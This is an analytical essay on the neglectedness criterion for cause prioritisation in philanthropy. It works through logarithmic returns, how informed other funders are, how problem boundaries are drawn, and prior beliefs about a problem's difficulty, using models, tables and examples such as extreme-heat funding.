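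Fields with almost no spending are harder to fit into the model. If nobody has spent anything, doubling the total still gives nothing, so tractability is undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem, unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. Another reply to Kwa described a practical problem too. Its writer had studied adaptation to extreme heat for an essay competition and could not find any organisations working on it that donors could fund. Donors might be able to create such organisations over time, but the writer doubted that returns in the meantime would be logarithmic. Even a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China is of little use to a foreign donor if the law prevents the donor from paying for it.

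Later evidence on extreme heat suggests that the field could have used more money than this writer thought. *Cause Exploration*, an August 2022 essay on South Asia, also found the field neglected, but identified tractable things to fund, such as air conditioning and changes to infrastructure. In August 2025 the climate funder ClimateWorks opened a call for proposals on heat in the cities of South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Building resilience to extreme heat* (Brown, Hitt and Gasteiger, 2026), the call drew 1,827 letters of interest in six weeks, requesting nearly $2 billion. ClimateWorks awarded $9.3 million, about half a percent of the amount requested, according to its *Meet the grantees from our global call for extreme heat solutions*.

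Asking for money doesn't prove that an applicant can use it well. Brown and colleagues also work for ClimateWorks and are appealing to other funders to give more. They attribute part of the demand to cuts in official aid, which led existing organisations to seek new funding. Some of the limits are real, since most cities lack the legal frameworks and credit ratings they would need to borrow for heat projects. And a call in 2025 can't show how many groups existed in 2022. But 63% of the applicants were new even to ClimateWorks, so one researcher's failure to find any organisations was weak evidence that there were none. A funder who suspects that a neglected field can't absorb money can test this fairly cheaply by inviting proposals.

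## The objection that low spending can be a bad sign

When a problem receives little money, funders may have overlooked it, or they may have considered it and decided that their money would do more good elsewhere. A donor who sees only the budget can't tell which. If funders decided against it, low spending is a bad sign, and a donor who follows the heuristic will keep choosing causes that better-informed people have rejected.

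### If other funders are already optimising

If all other donors shared your values, knew at least as much as you do, and put every dollar where it does the most good, they would move money into any cause with a higher marginal return until the advantage was gone. All the causes they funded would end up with the same marginal return. The causes' budgets would still differ, because better causes can absorb more money before returns fall to the common level, but you couldn't learn from a budget how much good the next dollar would do. A cause with no money would be a worse choice, because these donors would have left it unfunded only if even the first dollar there would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

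This argument relies on diminishing returns, and it works even if returns are exactly logarithmic. Call importance times tractability a cause's merit, so that the marginal return is merit divided by spending. Suppose cause A has a merit of 2 and cause B a merit of 200. Donors with $1.01 billion to divide would give $10 million to A and $1 billion to B, because the next $1 million then does 0.2 units of good in either. Someone who assumed the two causes were equally important and tractable would conclude from these budgets that another dollar does 100 times as much good in A as in B, when it does the same amount in both.

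If two causes look equally good and one gets 100 times more money, the difference is some evidence that they aren't equally good. The usual reply is that the heuristic applies only to causes that are equally important and tractable. That would be enough if donors could observe importance and tractability, but they can only estimate them.

### A model with unseen merit

One critic of the heuristic has built a model of this. It splits merit into a part P that the donor perceives and a part u that the donor can't see. With r for the resources going to the cause and n = 1/r for its neglectedness:

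- Good done = (P + u) · ln(r)
- Marginal return = (P + u)/r = (P + u) · n

The donor doesn't know u, so they have to use E[u|n], the average unseen merit of causes that look equally good and are equally neglected. The expected marginal return is then (P + E[u|n]) · n. If the donor's estimates are right on average, E[u|n] averages to zero over all causes, but it may be positive for well-funded causes and negative for neglected ones.

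If other people fund causes at random, or by values unrelated to the donor's, E[u|n] is zero at every level of neglectedness. The expected marginal return is simply P · n. It rises with neglectedness at a slope of P, which is the heuristic at full strength. If other funders know something about u and care about it, E[u|n] falls as n rises, and the slope becomes:

- Slope = P + E[u|n] + n · (change in E[u|n] per unit of n)

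The last term is negative, so on average the slope is less than P. The slope reaches zero when P + E[u|n] is proportional to r, meaning that a cause with twice the money has, on average, twice the merit, as in the earlier case of optimising donors.

The table shows how good other funders have to be at judging causes before this matters. Suppose half of all causes have a merit of 200 and half have a merit of 2, and the donor can't tell them apart, so P is 101 for each. Other funders try to give large budgets to the good causes and small budgets to the poor ones, but they sometimes misjudge a cause. The last two columns give the good done by the next dollar in the neglected cause, as a multiple of what it would do in the crowded one.

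| Chance that funders judge a cause correctly | Expected merit, small budget | Expected merit, large budget | Advantage if budgets are $10 million and $1 billion | Advantage if budgets are $100 million and $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 101 | 101 | 100 | 10 |
| 70% | 61 | 141 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 22 | 180 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 4 | 198 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |

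With a hundredfold gap in spending, the neglected cause is still the better choice when other funders are right 99% of the time, although the heuristic greatly exaggerates its advantage. With a tenfold gap, the advantage is almost gone when funders are right 90% of the time, and it reverses at about 92%. So the objection is serious for moderate differences in spending but much weaker for very large ones, because unseen merit must differ as much as spending to cancel the advantage. If Kwa is right that most problems lie within a factor of 100 in tractability, hidden differences in tractability can't easily explain a thousandfold gap in spending.

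Low spending can stop being an advantage if the neglected problem is impossible to solve. If the poor causes in the example had a merit of zero instead of 2, the hundredfold spending gap would give almost no advantage when the chance that the neglected cause is poor is 99%. At 100%, a dollar spent on it would be wasted.

This objection has less force against Cotton-Barratt's argument from ignorance. If nobody knows a problem's difficulty even to an order of magnitude, other funders don't know it either, so their budgets can't contain much information about it. But those funders may well know whether the problem is solvable at all, or whether anyone has a way to start on it. Scientists' doubts about research on ageing seem to be about these questions.

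A donor can account for this objection within the ITN framework by giving neglected problems lower tractability scores until there is evidence to the contrary. The critic observed that 80,000 Hours' solvability scores were nearly constant across problems, which meant that low spending raised a problem's priority with almost no reduction for lower expected tractability.

### Looking for neglect that has nothing to do with merit

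The critic's proposed fix is to look for causes that other people neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do. The clearest such reason is a difference in values. The researcher Paul Christiano had already worked out, in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), that if you care K times more about some outcome than society does, you should expect spending on it to do K times as much good, by your values, as other spending.

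The derivation assumes that society is efficient by its own standards. Suppose society is indifferent between K units of an outcome X, such as relief from animal suffering, and some basket of other goods. The K units and the basket must cost about the same, since otherwise society would buy more of whichever was cheaper. If you care K times more about X than society does, you value one unit of X as much as the whole basket. For the price of one basket, you can therefore buy K units of X, which are worth K baskets to you. Someone who cares ten times more about animal suffering than the average person should expect a tenfold return, all else equal.

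The same holds in the running example. Suppose a cause has a merit of 200 by your values but 20 by everyone else's. Other funders stop at $100 million, when the next $1 million would do 0.2 units of good by their values. By your values it would do 2 units, ten times what it would do elsewhere.

This repair is attractive because it assumes that other funders are well informed, which is the same assumption that defeats the simple heuristic. The size of the budget doesn't matter by itself, because a cause with $1 billion behind it can still be undervalued.

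The critic's model includes a version of this for many causes. A donor first estimates how strongly neglectedness depends on the difference in values, then ranks causes by the neglectedness that this difference predicts, ignoring their actual budgets. The expected marginal return rises with predicted neglectedness at the full slope of P, just as if other people had funded causes at random. Economists call this method instrumental variables and use it to separate the effect of one factor from the effects of others that usually accompany it. It works only if the difference in values is unrelated to unseen merit.

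Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, has given a reason to doubt that condition. In the comments on GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik pointed out that charity should be less efficient for people with highly unusual values, such as those who care about insect suffering nearly as much as the suffering of large animals. Karnofsky agreed, but replied that introspection about values is unreliable. If you seem to have found an extremely promising and totally ignored opportunity because your values differ enormously from everyone else's, that is a reason to doubt your values, though not an overwhelming one. Tomasik answered that how much you should doubt them depends on how far you expect other people to be trying to achieve the same thing as you. You have little reason to adjust if you think values are largely a matter of personal taste, but more if you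 think there are moral facts to discover, in which case you should use a smaller K.

80,000 Hours also set limits on the result. The relevant comparison is with the marginal funder, who cares least about the cause among those who still find it worth funding. The average person may care a tenth as much about farmed animals as you do, but if the people who pay for animal charities care roughly as much as you do, they have probably taken the opportunities that your values would favour. The result also covers only things that society was almost willing to fund. K doesn't help to judge an idea that nobody has seriously considered, which might be excellent or useless.

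Factors other than values can also lead people to neglect a problem for reasons unrelated to its merit. Christiano (2013) argues in *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* that philanthropists neglect work that won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. *Market efficiency of philanthropy* suggests that protection against global catastrophes may be underfunded because people respond too weakly to the size of a harm. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* tells readers to look for problems that affect distant people, animals or future generations, that are unlikely to happen, or that few people know about.

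GiveWell tried this sort of reasoning and found it less reliable than it sounds. In 2012 its best guess at a promising but ignored area was meta-research, the study of how to improve research, but it then found that several major funders were already interested. Tens of millions of dollars were also going to asteroid detection, though asteroid impacts had seemed too far-fetched to attract money. The Sloan Foundation, which ran a programme on biological threats, reported that US government spending on biodefence had grown from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010. Karnofsky concluded that one or two unusual major funders are enough to make a field crowded, so a donor has to find out who is working on it.

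### How well informed other donors are

Those findings led GiveWell to raise its estimate of how efficient philanthropy is. Karnofsky wrote that it seemed nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone had ignored, and that staff at large foundations were often analytical and well informed. But he still believed that a great deal of giving involves very little thought, and that hardly any philanthropists choose causes strategically. These views are compatible because a cause can have some funders but still far too few.

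*How efficient is the charitable market* argues that the market's efficiency is low. When GiveWell's founders first asked charities for evidence of their impact, some replied that no donor had ever asked before. A donor can easily buy more years of healthy life with bednets than through the popular Make-A-Wish Foundation, even though most people agree that health is valuable. But GiveWell has found it surprisingly hard to improve on the Gates Foundation's work in global health. The heuristic should therefore be more useful for choosing between causes that no single funder compares than between programmes that such foundations already compare.

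Philanthropy is also under less pressure to correct its mistakes. An investor who spots an underpriced share can profit from it and then has more money for the next one, but a donor who spots an underfunded cause can only spend on it or try to persuade others. GiveWell thinks recognition and pride in doing a job well partly take the place of profit, but neither gives a perceptive donor a bigger budget. A low share price also usually reflects the judgement of many analysts, whereas a small charitable budget may mean that hardly anyone has looked at the cause.

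Careful users of the heuristic already allow for the objection. 80,000 Hours asks whether there is any reason to expect markets, governments or other altruists not to solve the problem, and whether a research topic is new or lies between two disciplines, where academia is most likely to miss it. This answers the objection well, but it makes the spending figure less important, because once a donor knows why a cause is neglected, most of the case for funding it rests on that reason. Feng, whose main complaint is that the heuristic ignores increasing returns, adds that low funding may reflect a lack of projects that could grow.

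### "It's not neglected"

The opposite mistake is to treat high spending as a reason to stop investigating a cause. Another critic often hears "but that's not neglected" as an argument against a project, and thinks the concept has done effective altruism a lot of harm. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported work on computational protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. US politics is a standard example of a crowded cause, but newcomers to polling and message-testing have outperformed established organisations. This critic would drop neglectedness as a separate factor and ask directly how much good more money would do now.

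Defenders replied that these are neglected parts of crowded fields, so the heuristic favors them when people apply it to each part rather than the whole field. They also said that a donor needs to know whether someone else would do the work anyway. Both replies seem right, but they support the complaint about how people use the heuristic in practice. Finding a neglected part requires looking inside the crowded field, and people usually treat "it's not neglected" as a reason not to look.

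The model with unseen merit also supports this objection. A large budget lowers the return on the next dollar, but it is also evidence that informed people think the work is worthwhile. In the example, when other funders were right 90% of the time, a cause with ten times the money was almost as good a choice as the less-funded one. Spending is therefore most useful for deciding which of thousands of causes to investigate first. A donor who can examine a specific project and check that nobody else is about to fund it should give much less weight to its field's total budget.

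### What evidence would settle it

A direct test would compare the merit of many causes with their budgets. The closer merit is to being proportional to spending, the better other funders are at allocating money.

A donor's estimates of merit leave out whatever other funders know and the donor doesn't. Better evidence would come from comparing the results of a funder's grants in neglected fields with those of its grants in crowded ones. A defender of the heuristic cited successes from using it, and the critic who built the model agreed that such a record could be very important and asked for details. A list of successes such as the work on lead in turmeric wouldn't be enough, because the funder would also have to count the neglected fields where its money achieved nothing.

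Records of what funders have turned down would also help. GiveWell publishes the names of charities it examined and decided not to prioritise, but few grantmakers do the same. Such records would let a donor distinguish causes that informed people had studied and rejected from those nobody had studied. The dates would matter too, since a five-year-old rejection may rest on outdated evidence.

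## The objection that problems have no fixed boundaries

Whether a field looks crowded depends on how broadly a donor defines it. Computational protein design looks crowded if the donor counts all spending on science, but much less so if the donor counts only spending on protein design. On 80,000 Hours' scale, narrowing a $1 billion field to a part that receives $10 million raises the neglectedness score enough to determine how the problem ranks, unless the scores for importance and tractability change too.

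Taken to an extreme, this produces absurd results. Suppose helping any poor person costs the same. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money, so it scores badly on neglectedness. But some poor person receives no aid, so "the cause of helping that person" gets an infinite score, even though a dollar would do just as much good for any other poor person. Real cases can come close to this. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes problems that seemingly nobody works on, such as the treatment of rodents that people feed to pet snakes.

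Some critics conclude that donors should compare projects instead of problems. A project has a budget and an expected result, and nobody has to decide how much of the world's spending belongs to it.

### Whether a donor needs the three factors

One critic argues that the usual definitions defeat the framework's purpose, which is to help people who can't estimate cost-effectiveness. Anyone who has all three figures already has the information that determines cost-effectiveness, so calculating neglectedness seems pointless. It is also unnecessary under informal definitions. If "tractable" means that a given sum would solve a lot of the problem, then importance and tractability are enough to determine the good done per dollar.

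This goes too far as a point of logic, since someone can learn a field's area by measuring two sides without knowing the area beforehand. But when a defender of the framework argued that the separate factors are easier to guess for AI safety research, another participant saw no difference, because either method requires guessing how much money it would take to solve the problem. That seems right for tractability, the factor that causes most of the trouble. Splitting the question into three only helps if people can guess the effect of doubling resources more accurately than the total amount of money needed.

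The critic's alternative is to define tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. Neglectedness then becomes one of several things that affect it, along with political opposition, economic incentives and the amount of coordination a solution requires. On a graph of good done against resources, importance is the height the curve eventually reaches, past spending is the current position along it, and the other factors determine its shape. A donor would:

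1. Rank problems by importance divided by the resources they receive.
2. Assess the other factors as if the problems were equally neglected.
3. Judge whether differences in those factors are large enough to change the ranking.

For example, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewable energy as a response to climate change, but it is arguably less popular at any level of funding. The donor has to judge which difference matters more, because there are no scores to add up. This approach makes it clearer how little the donor knows, but it doesn't solve the boundary problem, because the poor person who receives no aid would still rank highest in the first step.

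The critic therefore prefers to skip the framework whenever a direct estimate is possible. For example, the economist Lant Pritchett compared research on economic growth with a programme to help poor households that returned about $1,720 in benefits per $1,000 spent. Pritchett supposed that the world has 40,000 economists, each costing $150,000 a year, which comes to $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. Even if the economists' work did nothing except make that change 4 percentage points more likely, it was a better investment than the programme. Pritchett did not have to decide how large "the problem of economic growth" is, or what share of it China's growth solved.

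The 4 points are a guess, and one reader doubted that economists deserved much credit, since developing countries everywhere were already looking to the West for lessons. Even with better evidence about China, the estimate would still be an average over everything economists did in fifty years, whereas a donor needs to know what the next economist would add. In the running example of a problem with a log-uniform prior, the first 1,000 units of effort each have a 0.0005 chance of success on average, about seven times the chance from the next unit. To get from the average to the marginal return, the donor has to know how quickly returns diminish and how much work has already been done, so they still need to consider neglectedness.

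### The best project in each problem

*Doing Good Badly?* (Plant, 2019), an Oxford philosophy thesis, makes the fullest case for comparing projects. The relevant chapter also appeared separately as *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*. Plant argues that no one can put a figure on a problem's tractability without thinking, at least vaguely, about particular things people could do. Since the aim is to do the most good, what matters in Plant's view is the best project we know of. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" is therefore shorthand for saying that the best known projects against poverty do more good per dollar than the best known projects against climate change.

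On this view, the boundaries don't affect the final choice. Merging poverty and climate change into one category would leave the best project in it as good as before.

Plant does allow donors to reject a whole problem for a reason that applies to all of its solutions. Every solution may be hopeless, which is how he sees gun control in America. Other people may be about to solve the problem anyway, or it may be so small that even solving it completely would do little good, as with saving a rare species of beetle. Otherwise, Plant thinks donors have to assess the solutions themselves. The danger is that people divide the world into problems, look briefly at each, and dismiss those where they see nothing good, which leaves them little reason to look again. Plant suggests that this may be part of why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

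This is a good account of what a ranking of problems means, but it helps little in deciding which projects to examine first. Plant acknowledges that this is unsatisfying. There are far too many possible projects to examine them all, and a donor can learn few things about a field before studying it, one of which is roughly how much is spent on it. It therefore matters how much that figure changes when someone draws the field's boundaries differently.

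### What splitting a problem does

Under logarithmic returns we can work this out. Take a problem that is worth V if solved, with z already spent and a box of width w. Judged at the outset, the chance that the next dollar solves it is 1/(zw), so the expected return on that dollar is V/(zw). Now split the problem into two halves, each with half the value and half the spending. If we are as uncertain about each half as we were about the whole, w stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible difficulty. For each half:

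- Return on the next dollar = (V/2) / ((z/2) · w) = V/(zw)

Each half is twice as neglected and half as important, so nothing changes. The same is true of a hundred equal parts.

An uneven split is different. If the parts have values V₁ and V₂ and past spending z₁ and z₂, their returns are V₁/(z₁w) and V₂/(z₂w). These are equal only if value and spending are divided in the same proportions. To see what the figure for the whole problem means, spread one dollar across both parts in proportion to existing spending, so that z₁/z of it goes to part 1 and z₂/z to part 2:

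- Return on the spread dollar = (z₁/z) · V₁/(z₁w) + (z₂/z) · V₂/(z₂w) = (V₁ + V₂)/(zw) = V/(zw)

The figure for the whole problem is therefore correct for a dollar distributed across its parts the way existing money is, but not for a dollar that a donor aims at one part.

Suppose that a problem worth $20 billion consists of two equally valuable parts, and that 99% of past spending went to part A. With w at 13.8, as in the running example:

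| | Value if solved | Spent so far | Expected return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1.45 |
| Part A | $10 billion | $990 million | $0.73 |
| Part B | $10 billion | $10 million | $72 |

A donor who could instead fund a project that returns $5 per dollar would reject the problem as a whole, even though part B is more than ten times better than that project. If neither part has been solved and the donor updates on those failures, part B's lead over part A shrinks from 99-fold to about 60-fold, because the failures rule out more of part A's box.

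So a donor should split a problem wherever the split separates well-funded work from poorly funded work of similar value. Repeated splitting eventually leads to single projects, the level at which the critics wanted to start. Cotton-Barratt applies logarithmic returns both to single problems and to wide areas, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Both can be right, because the derivation shows that the whole has logarithmic returns if every part does and money keeps flowing to the parts in the same proportions.

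Splitting a problem this way is valid only if the parts are really separate. If the $990 million spent on part A produced methods that also work on part B, much of that money counts towards B, and $10 million understates the progress on B. The example of the poor person without aid fails for a different reason. Helping them isn't a problem of unknown difficulty, and by assumption it costs as much as helping anyone else, so the return never depended on past spending. The infinite score also disappears when we apply the model properly, because the formula holds only between x and y. Below x, the least effort that could be enough, the next dollar has no chance of solving the problem by itself.

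Sometimes it is better to look at the broader problem, because one piece of work may help with several parts of it, and a donor who looks at each part separately will miss some of that work's value. But the donor should then estimate the value of the shared work, which may be a small fraction of everything in the broad category.

### Broad importance and narrow spending

Splitting does no harm as long as all three factors refer to the same thing. In 2025 a sympathetic critic of the framework collected ways in which they fail to. The simplest is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting its resources. For example, effective altruists sometimes work on "improving institutional decision-making". Someone might estimate its importance by asking how good it would be if governments and other key institutions made saner decisions, and its neglectedness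 by counting the people who work on it under that name. But many other people already help institutions make better decisions, and they have probably found a lot of the easier improvements.

People can also undercount spending because they tend to know about work in their own country and social circle. They may miss an approach that others tried and abandoned years ago, or forget money that will arrive later. When a complete count is impossible, donors often compare one slice of spending, such as American spending in 2023 on farmed animals and on wildlife conservation. This comparison is fair only if the slice is a similar share of total spending on each problem.

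Another mistake is to count the value of solving a whole problem when an approach could solve only part of it. No amount of money for vaccines, for example, would end all illness. If an approach can solve at most 5% of a problem, and doubling its funding would achieve a tenth of that, then the doubling solves 0.5% of the problem, not 10%. The error is hard to notice when nobody can picture solving the problem. Someone might multiply the value of allocating resources well across many galaxies by a typical figure for tractability, and conclude that the subject deserves money now, without asking what anyone alive today could do about it.

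The same critic gives a recipe for exploiting this, which also shows the danger in assuming that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Start with a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Then find another 100,000 unvaccinated people whom nobody is trying to reach, because they live in a war zone, and redefine the problem to include them:

- Importance rises about 1,000-fold.
- Neglectedness stays the same, because hardly any money goes to the people in the war zone.
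- Tractability falls, but by no more than 100-fold if we trust the range.

The grant now looks at least ten times better, although it will still buy the same vaccines for the same people. Adding problems worth a million times more would make the grant look 10,000 times better.

The error is in the last step. If doubling the budget would vaccinate ten more of the original 100 people, it would solve 10% of the original problem but only about 0.01% of the enlarged one. Tractability therefore falls 1,000-fold, which exactly cancels the rise in importance. The enlarged problem is outside the hundredfold range because nobody has a plan for reaching the war zone, and the argument for the range excludes problems without a plan. Strictly speaking, then, the recipe misuses the range and doesn't refute it. But people also make this mistake by accident. The critic admits to having done so in documents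 about preparing for very rapid progress in AI, where it is natural to describe success so broadly that it includes things nobody knows how to influence.

### Differences in the scale of returns

Even with consistent boundaries, two problems with equal spending can be at different points on their returns curves. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, separates three meanings of "neglected": that more money would allow promising work to go ahead, that you care about the cause much more than society does, or that few people and dollars go to it. Only the first is close to what a donor wants to know, but the others are easier to measure, so Oesterheld expects most people to use those. To estimate a marginal return from a budget, they also need to know the scale and shape of the returns curve.

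For example, suppose that two health programmes would be equally valuable if completed, and that each has received $100 million. One consists of $100 million of known work and is finished, while the other consists of $10 billion of known work and has barely begun. A donor who saw only the money spent so far would call them equally neglected.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the returns curve. If returns are exactly logarithmic, the slope at a given level of spending is V/(zw), even if the curve is stretched to cover a hundred times more money. Oesterheld's point about scale is therefore strongest for problems made up of known jobs and weakest for problems of unknown difficulty, provided that spending is well inside the box.

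People's habits in describing problems can hide these differences. One reader of the argument for the hundredfold range observed that people seem to redefine problems so that they always remain mostly unsolved. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, but hardly anyone describes undernourishment as more than 90% solved. Most people treat feeding those who are still undernourished as the whole problem. If 10% of the population is undernourished, a programme that feeds 1% of the population solves 1% of the problem when it is defined as feeding everyone, and 10% when it is defined as feeding the undernourished. Importance is ten times smaller on the narrower definition, so the good done per dollar is the same. But a donor learns very little from comparing tractability scores alone, and some of the apparent similarity between problems may come from people's habit of defining problems at a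 size where the next effort would make visible progress.

### Keeping the boundaries consistent

A defender of the framework can reply that these are mistakes in using it, and that one rule prevents most of them. The rule is to decide which work counts as spending on the problem, and then to include in the problem's importance only what that work could achieve.

Suppose much saner institutions would be worth 1,000 units of value. Everything that makes institutions saner has received $1 billion, including $10 million for work labelled institutional decision-making. Counting everything gives 1 unit of value per $1 million spent. If the labelled work could achieve at most 1% of the total value, counting only that work gives 10 units for $10 million, which is the same ratio. Dividing the full 1,000 units by the labelled $10 million gives a ratio 100 times too high. If the labelled work could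 achieve 5% of the total value, its ratio would be five times the average for the whole field, which would be a reason to prefer it. For alignment research, a large part of the dispute is about which spending to count.

The rule also helps with new approaches to old problems. When fracking made more oil and gas deposits accessible, the right problem to assess was extracting those deposits. Past spending on ordinary wells was a poor guide to the returns on drilling, but it would also have been wrong to treat all the world's oil as untouched.

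A donor who is unsure where a problem's boundary belongs can go badly wrong by averaging each factor over the possible definitions. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a defence of the formula, notes that estimates of the factors are not independent, but says people exaggerate how much this matters. It can matter a great deal when the boundaries are uncertain. Suppose that a problem has an importance of 1 and a tractability of 10% on a narrow definition, and an importance of 100 and a tractability of 0.1% on a broad one. The product is 0.1 in both cases. But if the donor gives each definition equal weight and averages the factors first, importance is 50.5, tractability is 5.05%, and the product is 2.55, about 25 times the correct figure. The donor can avoid this error by calculating the product for each definition before averaging.

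Both of the framework's critics accept that it can work in easy cases. The one who prefers direct estimates thinks comparing malaria with diabetes on scale and neglectedness is meaningful, and regards infinite scores as an edge case. The one who described the vaccination recipe finds the framework useful for quick comparisons of narrow, well-defined problems of the same kind, again using malaria and diabetes as the example. People can picture a solution to either disease, and the money spent on each is of a similar type, so errors in counting it are more likely to cancel out.

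They are much less likely to cancel out between, say, diabetes and the allocation of resources in space. A donor comparing problems like these will learn more by writing down what the next grant would pay for, whom it would employ and what those people could finish in a few years. If nobody can do this for one of the problems, a high neglectedness score is a poor reason to fund it.

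## Other beliefs about difficulty, and what a long failure teaches

A donor who can't say what the next grant would achieve has to use general beliefs about how hard the problem is. The derivation of the one-over-resources rule assumed one such belief, the flat box, but few people's beliefs have exactly that shape. Someone may think that moderate difficulty is more likely than extreme difficulty, or that the problem may have no solution. The less these differences change the rule, the more a donor can rely on the heuristic.

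A simple check is to multiply z by h(z), the hazard rate after z resources have failed to solve the problem. The product is the tractability of a problem that nobody has solved yet. If z·h(z) is 0.15, a 1% increase in total resources has about a 0.15% chance of solving it. If the hazard rate after failure is exactly proportional to one over resources, z·h(z) is the same at every level of spending.

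### Beliefs with and without a scale

Suppose we know so little about a problem's scale that a given percentage increase in resources must have the same chance of success whether 10 units have failed or 10 million. Then the probability that D exceeds z must follow a power law, proportional to z^(−α) for some constant α. This is the Pareto distribution, and its hazard rate is α/z.

We can't derive α from ignorance alone. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate it from a broad class of already solved problems, and thought most of us would find it easier to guess the width of a box than α. An α of 0.15 gives a 10% chance of success in the next doubling, the same as Kwa's baseline. It also implies that the median difficulty is always about 100 times whatever has been spent so far, so if $1 billion has been spent on a problem without success, there is an even chance that solving it will take more than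 $100 billion in total.

At the other extreme, a chemist who tests compounds at random may know that about one in 1,400 works, so each test has the same chance of success no matter how many have failed. D then has an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is a constant λ, and past spending doesn't affect the value of the next dollar.

If the chemist doesn't know the success rate λ, failures become informative again. Suppose the chemist's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution, which covers positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. After z failed tests, the expected value of λ is a/(b + z), which is close to a/z once z is much larger than b. The one-over-resources pattern therefore also appears when success is random and the problem has no fixed threshold, provided we don't know the success rate. Laplace's rule of succession gives a similar result. Someone who starts out thinking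 every success rate equally likely should put the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures.

Many people's beliefs lie between the exponential and the Pareto. They have a best guess at the difficulty but could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, expresses this. If m is the median, σ the standard deviation of ln D, and u = ln(z/m)/σ, then:

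- h(z) = φ(u) / (z · σ · (1 − Φ(u)))

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of u. With σ = 2.3, one standard deviation is one order of magnitude. The table compares the four beliefs, using a median of 1,000 units for all but the Pareto, which has no fixed scale.

| Belief about difficulty | h(z) | z·h(z) at z = 10 | z·h(z) at z = 1,000 | z·h(z) at z = 100,000 |
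|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 0.15 | α/z | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000 | 1/(z · ln(y/z)) | 0.087 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.3 | as above | 0.024 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Exponential | λ = 0.00069 | 0.0069 | 0.69 | 69 |

(The last figure in the exponential row is academic. Anyone who held that belief and then saw 100,000 units fail should conclude that they had the success rate wrong.)

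Suppose one unsolved problem has received 10 units of spending and another has received 1,000. The next unit is 100 times as likely to solve the neglected problem as the other under the Pareto belief, 60 times under the log-uniform, 7 times under the lognormal and equally likely under the exponential. So the heuristic never picks the worse problem, but a donor with even a vague best guess about difficulty should expect a much smaller advantage than the 100-fold difference in spending. The log-uniform and lognormal beliefs differ less at higher spending, and both give an advantage of about 33 times when the two problems have received 1,000 and 100,000 units.

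This lognormal belief narrowly fails Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, because the tenfold range around its median contains 38% of the probability, above the limit of 30%. A lognormal needs a σ of about 3 to pass. Even then, z·h(z) rises 15-fold as z goes from a hundredth of the median to 100 times the median, so passing the test does not guarantee that returns are close to logarithmic across the whole range.

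### The chance that the problem is impossible

Each of these beliefs assumes that enough effort would eventually succeed. Let q be the probability, at the outset, that no amount would. If S(z) is the probability that a solvable problem would still be unsolved after z resources, then after that much failure:

- Chance that the problem is impossible = q / (q + (1 − q) · S(z))

The log-uniform belief covers six orders of magnitude. If q is 20%, then after failure through five of the six, S(z) is 1/6 and the chance that the problem is impossible has tripled to 60%. The chance of ever solving it has halved, from 80% to 40%. But the chance that the next doubling solves it has risen from 4% at the outset to 12%, because any solution must now lie within the last order of magnitude.

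With the lognormal belief, the effect of the same 20% is more drastic:

| Resources spent, relative to the median | Chance from the next doubling if the problem is certainly solvable | Chance from the next doubling if q was 20% | Chance by now that it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 9.9% | 7.7% | 23% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 33% |
| 10 | 39% | 15% | 61% |
| 100 | 53% | 4.4% | 92% |

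Suppose two people agree about how hard a problem is if it can be solved, but only one of them thinks there is a 20% chance that it's impossible. At the start, they give similar odds that the next doubling of spending will solve it. After spending has reached 100 times their median estimate of what a solution would take, without success, the person who considers the problem solvable gives the next doubling about 12 times the chance that the other does.

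The chance that the next doubling succeeds is the probability we gave to difficulties within that doubling, divided by all the probability that failure has not yet ruled out, including the chance that the problem is impossible. Failure always shrinks the denominator. The chance of success therefore rises if the numerator stays the same, as in the box, or shrinks more slowly than the denominator. It falls if the numerator shrinks faster, which happens once we have passed the difficulties we thought most likely and substantial probability remains that the problem is impossible or far harder.

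A problem that might have an easy trick is like this too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a trick solves it within 1 to 100 units, and otherwise the difficulty could lie anywhere from 100 units to a trillion. At 50 units, the next doubling has a 13% chance of solving it, but at 100 units, with the trick ruled out, the chance falls to 3%. A donor should therefore be less keen on this problem after the first 100 units, for reasons that have little to do with crowding.

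Whether a problem is impossible depends on how the funder states it. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomials can be inverted. Mathematicians had struggled with the conjecture since 1939, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Everyone who had tried to prove it had been attempting something impossible. The counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Over those 87 years of failure, a funder who wanted a proof should have grown steadily more doubtful of getting one, while a funder who only wanted the question settled had reason to put a larger share of the money into looking for a counterexample.

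### A bad approach or a hard problem

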